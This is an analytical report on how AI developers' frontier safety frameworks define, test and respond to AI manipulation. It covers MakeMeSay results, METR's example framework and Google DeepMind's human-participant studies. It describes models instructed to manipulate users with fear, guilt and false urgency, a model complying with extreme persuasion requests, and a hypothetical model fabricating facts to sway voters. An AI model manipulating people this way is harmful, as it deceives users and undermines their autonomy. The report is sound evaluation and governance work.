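The test is MakeMeSay, a game OpenAI devised. One model, the attacker, has to get another model to say a secret codeword without using the word first. The attacker loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of the older Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did poorly even on a simple test.

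This result is only somewhat reassuring, because the game doesn't need the same skills as persuading people. It rewards steering a conversation covertly, whereas the chatbots in the political experiments relied mostly on information, so a model could be bad at the game but very good at persuading people with information. The test also involved no human participants. xAI doesn't explain why the newer model did worse than the older one, so the score may partly reflect unwillingness to play rather than inability.

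### What a fuller entry would look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives some idea of what the two companies could have written. METR drafted it for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code, though the November version also uses SB 53. METR stresses that the draft is not a recommendation and may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53.

| | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, June 2026 | METR's example, 2025 |
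| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names manipulation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets a threshold? | No, still researching | Mentions tiers but publishes none | Left blank |
| Has a test? | No, still researching | None in the framework; MakeMeSay in the April model card | The August draft suggests two studies of persuasion |
| Does anything follow? | General promise to pause; ban on manipulative use | General rule to proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Six safeguards |

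The best defence of Microsoft and xAI for not having a good manipulation threshold is that METR, which specialises in frontier frameworks, didn't offer even an illustrative number. For cyberattacks, METR proposes a tier that a model reaches by solving, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR notes that the developer should define a measurable tier, but leaves an ellipsis in place of a definition.

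But a company can adopt safeguards before it has a threshold. METR's list starts with not training or prompting a model to secretly influence users' opinions. It also includes publishing the model's instructions, working with the platforms that use it, watching for large-scale political propaganda, training and filtering against manipulative use, and prohibiting such use. In their frameworks, Microsoft commits to only one of these safeguards specifically for manipulation, the prohibition, and xAI commits to none. METR's example of working with platforms is a social network limiting uses of a model that favour one political group. This should be unusually easy for xAI, because Grok already runs on Elon Musk's social network, X.

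### Did the Code cause the additions?

The evidence is strong that Microsoft added manipulation because of the Code. Its change log cites the Code, and the two risks Microsoft added were the only ones on the Code's list missing from its framework. Both definitions are worded similarly to the Code's. The log also cites the New York and California laws and doesn't match each change to a law, but California's definition gave Microsoft no reason to add manipulation.

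xAI's revisions come close to a natural experiment. When the company rewrote its framework for California in December, it left manipulation out, and when it rewrote the framework around the Code in June, it put manipulation in. The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the signature, since xAI had signed the previous summer and the new version took effect about a month before the Commission's powers did. Microsoft acted almost six months before that date, though, so the prospect of enforcement can't be the whole explanation.

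Amazon signed the entire Code but has not added manipulation to its public framework, which complicates this account. The Code's publication rules may explain the omission. Amazon could have given the AI Office a fuller document than the one on its website, and a signatory needn't publish a framework at all if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The absence of manipulation from a signatory's public framework is therefore weak evidence that the company is ignoring the risk.

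A company could add the risk without the Code. NVIDIA, which is not a signatory, listed persuasion before the Code was final. Microsoft and xAI could also have been responding to the persuasion experiments of 2025, but neither company cites them in its framework.

The Code probably explains why both companies named manipulation in 2026, and why they used that label. It has had much less visible effect on thresholds, the subject of Measure 4.1. xAI may have tiers that it keeps private, but Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to set its criteria. The Code has no exception for a specified risk that a company doesn't yet know how to measure, so Microsoft's framework appears to fall short of the Code unless the chapter applies to none of Microsoft's own models.

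## How do Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA treat manipulation?

Of the four companies, Google DeepMind has done the most to address manipulation. It has a threshold for manipulation, tests models against it with human participants, and says what must happen if a model reaches it. OpenAI removed its threshold for persuasion. Anthropic covers manipulation in a document written for regulators, and NVIDIA lists the risk but sets no threshold for it.

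### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for manipulation first appeared in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Most of this needs interpretation:

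- **Size of the effect.** The framework gives no number for "substantially" or for "severe scale".
- **Beliefs and behaviour.** The wording requires both to change, so a shift in what people say they think wouldn't be enough.
- **High-stakes contexts.** Google DeepMind chooses these itself, and the framework doesn't list them. It has so far tested public policy, finance and health.
- **Interactions.** People have to deal with the model directly. A model that wrote brilliant propaganda for someone else to post wouldn't obviously count.
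- **Additional harm.** The comparison is with a world without generative AI, as in Meta's 2026 framework.

As with Meta, rival chatbots don't make Google DeepMind's threshold harder to reach. But the company does consider rival models when deciding whether to release a model that has reached it. If those rivals are similarly capable and have weak safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk, so risk creep is still possible.

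Google DeepMind marks the threshold as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but the threshold still has consequences. Google DeepMind said in the 2025 framework that its exploratory thresholds for misalignment had no criteria for accepting the risk, but it made no such exception for manipulation.

### What happens if a model reaches it

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, in April 2026. It keeps the wording of the manipulation threshold and describes the process around it in more detail.

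Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each Critical Capability Level (CCL). When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan can include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

If a model reaches the Critical Capability Level itself, Google DeepMind has to develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept that argument before a general release. Development and internal use can continue in the meantime.

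The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model without its safeguards. In 2025 the recommendation for manipulation was level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind argued against stronger security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Meta uses much the same reasoning in its fourth test to exclude gradual harms from its framework.

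Version 3.1 raises the recommended security level for manipulation to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks have the same recommended level.

Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. CBRN weapons and misalignment each have one, but manipulation does not yet. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against both the lower and higher levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the new tier because it makes the company manage risks before they become severe. A lower level would be especially useful for manipulation, where the harm may well come from many small effects.

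### How Google DeepMind tests for it

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google representative, asked what the company was doing about the danger, pointed to a new set of evaluations, some with human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first results.

Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with arguments for or against the position. The company then compared how many people in each group changed their views, signed a petition or agreed to donate money.

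Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, with no sign that this made it more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, so 1 would mean the model did no better than the baseline without AI. Google DeepMind says the result is below its alert threshold, but doesn't give the threshold ratio in either the model card or the framework, so outsiders can't check this claim.

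### The study of 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

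1. The first group read cards that favoured one side.
2. The second talked with a model that had a hidden goal but also instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
3. The third talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

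The researchers measured two things. The first was **propensity**, which is how often the model tries to manipulate. Another language model read the policy conversations and looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them.

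**Efficacy** is how often people change their views or behaviour. The table compares the cards with the model given manipulative instructions. The percentages come from the study's published counts, with odds ratios in brackets.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved at least halfway towards the extreme of a view they already leaned to | 47% with cards, 56% with the model (1.46) | 17%, 49% (4.76) | 58%, 59% (1.04) |
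| Switched sides | 31%, 49% (2.10) | 35%, 65% (3.44) | 46%, 55% (1.42) |
| Committed money | 12%, 15% (1.25) | 52%, 62% (1.52) | 10%, 11% (1.16) |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the odds ratios depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. In the first row, the model strengthened people's views least often in finance, yet finance has by far the highest ratio because its cards did very badly. The figure of 4.76 is also well above the maximum of 3.6 reported in the model card for the same model, and the study doesn't compare it with the alert threshold.

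People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. In the policy experiments, the increase in donations was not statistically significant, though people were more likely to sign a petition (40%, against 34% with the cards).

When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more effective in nine of twelve comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

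### Can a study like this show that a model has crossed the threshold?

The study is probably not enough on its own. It covers part of the definition fairly well, since it measures beliefs and behaviour in important contexts against a baseline without AI. But it doesn't measure severe harm, and ethically it couldn't. Someone still has to estimate how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effects would last and what those people would go on to do. King (2026), announcing the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

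The threshold is also about manipulative capabilities, whereas the study measures persuasion of any kind, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The model was usually about as persuasive without instructions to manipulate as with them, so much of the effect may come from ordinary argument.

A low score also has limits as evidence. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so we can infer little about other countries from the framework test on 610 British participants. A short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot may also understate what a model could do over months with someone who trusts it.

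The method is most useful for detecting changes between models. If a new model influenced far more people than its predecessors did in the same experiment, Google DeepMind would have good reason to investigate further. Other companies could make the same comparison because Google DeepMind has released the materials, which makes it harder for them to argue in late 2026 that they have no way to start testing.

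### OpenAI dropped its threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It covered both conversations and fixed content such as articles, and it did not distinguish fair persuasion from unfair. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. A model at the critical level for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

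OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024, so it could not have released a model rated one level higher until it reduced the risk to medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework around five criteria. Four closely match Meta's tests, with "severe" in place of "catastrophic", and the fifth is that a risk must be measurable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Severity is the more likely one, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a stolen election might cause neither. Measurability is unlikely, since OpenAI had been comparing its models' arguments with replies that people wrote on a Reddit debating forum.

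OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may well prevent harm, but none of them commits OpenAI to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it, or to hold the model back if it is alarmingly persuasive.

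Some evidence supports OpenAI's approach. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any trick to get round its safeguards.

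So Google DeepMind, the company with the manipulation threshold, had the least restrained model. The two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how effective a model is at manipulation, whereas Kowal and colleagues measured how willing it is. Their result still seems at odds with Google DeepMind's own report, in which outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and found few overtly harmful replies. The two groups used different prompts and different standards for what counts as harmful, which may explain the difference.

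### Anthropic's two documents

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR compared, left out persuasion because Anthropic considered it too poorly understood. Anthropic left open the possibility of adding it later, whereas OpenAI decided that persuasion was the wrong kind of risk for its framework.

Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. The company says the framework does cover harmful manipulation. SB 53 gives Anthropic no reason to cover it, so the more likely explanation is the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed.

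Splitting the subject this way means that comparisons of voluntary frameworks, including METR's, can undercount what companies do. The "no" for Anthropic in METR's table is accurate for its Responsible Scaling Policy but not for the company as a whole.

Another is that the two documents are enforced differently. Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy at any time, and if it breaks a promise there, it answers mainly to public opinion. Regulators can act on a compliance document. California can fine a company for violating its own published framework, and the European Commission can demand information and restrict a model. Commitments on manipulation may therefore be easier to enforce in the compliance framework than they would have been in the voluntary policy.

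The drawback is that a compliance document tends to change when the law does. If the EU dropped manipulation from its list, Anthropic would have no voluntary commitment to fall back on. A voluntary framework is also where a company explains which dangers would make it hold back a model even without a legal requirement, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's did not list manipulation.

Google DeepMind uses one public framework for both purposes, which makes it easier for outsiders to see what the company has committed to. Regulators may still receive more detail than the public. The framework's 2025 version uses the EU's term "systemic risk" once, in a promise to review whether the framework is suitable for managing such risk.

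### NVIDIA's risk scores

NVIDIA releases AI models as well as chips. Its 2025 framework lists persuasion and manipulation as a possible frontier risk, and describes it in terms of influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values. This description is broader than Google DeepMind's definition because it includes content that people read without talking to the model.

NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, based on factors such as what the model can do, what people will use it for and how autonomously it acts. At the top two levels, NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. It also says it will initially restrict access to the weights of a model that shows frontier capabilities.

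A high score therefore has consequences, but NVIDIA doesn't say how persuasive a model must be to get one. The score describes the model as a whole, so a very persuasive model could score low if it's meant for a harmless purpose, and an unpersuasive one could score high if it has a lot of autonomy.

### A worked example: ten points before an election

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a new model. A month before a national election, it recruits 3,000 voters and has half of them talk with the model for ten minutes while it argues for one candidate. The other half talk with it about something unrelated. Afterwards, the first group's support for the candidate is ten points higher on a 100-point scale. This effect is large but realistic, since chatbots moved opposing voters by about that much in the experiments in Canada and Poland.

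None of the eight companies' public frameworks would clearly require a delay.

| Company | What its framework would require next |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Decide whether the result reaches the alert threshold. If so, assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response plan. |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Nothing. The Model Spec and the ban on political campaigning apply whatever the result. |
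| Anthropic | Nothing under version 2.2 of the voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers the risk, so the result would be relevant there. |
| NVIDIA | Consider the result when scoring the model. A score of 4 or 5 means a detailed assessment and committee approval. |
| Meta | Nothing, unless the same ability made the model much better at large-scale scams. |
| Amazon | Nothing, because the result falls outside its three domains. |
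| Microsoft | Consider the result under a tracked risk that has no levels yet. The promise to pause applies only if Microsoft decides that it can't reduce the risk enough. |
| xAI | Judge whether the risk is acceptable, without a published tier to compare it with. |

Google DeepMind would have the most to do, but would probably still release the model. The trial measured a stated preference, but the company's threshold also requires a change in behaviour. The company would also need to know whether the ten points came from many existing supporters becoming slightly keener or from a smaller group switching sides, because only the second would be likely to change an election result.

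Six of the eight companies (all but Meta and NVIDIA) have signed the Code's safety chapter. If the chapter applies to the model, these companies would also have to compare the result with a measurable tier for manipulation, perhaps in a document that only the AI Office can read.

Suppose the transcripts show that the model made up facts in a third of its replies. Most definitions would then class this as manipulation rather than persuasion, but few entries in the table would change. Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near its threshold, so ten points gained by lying would count about as much as ten points gained by argument. OpenAI would have a clear reason to retrain the model, but that reason would come from the Model Spec. The dishonesty limit that xAI dropped in June might also have applied.
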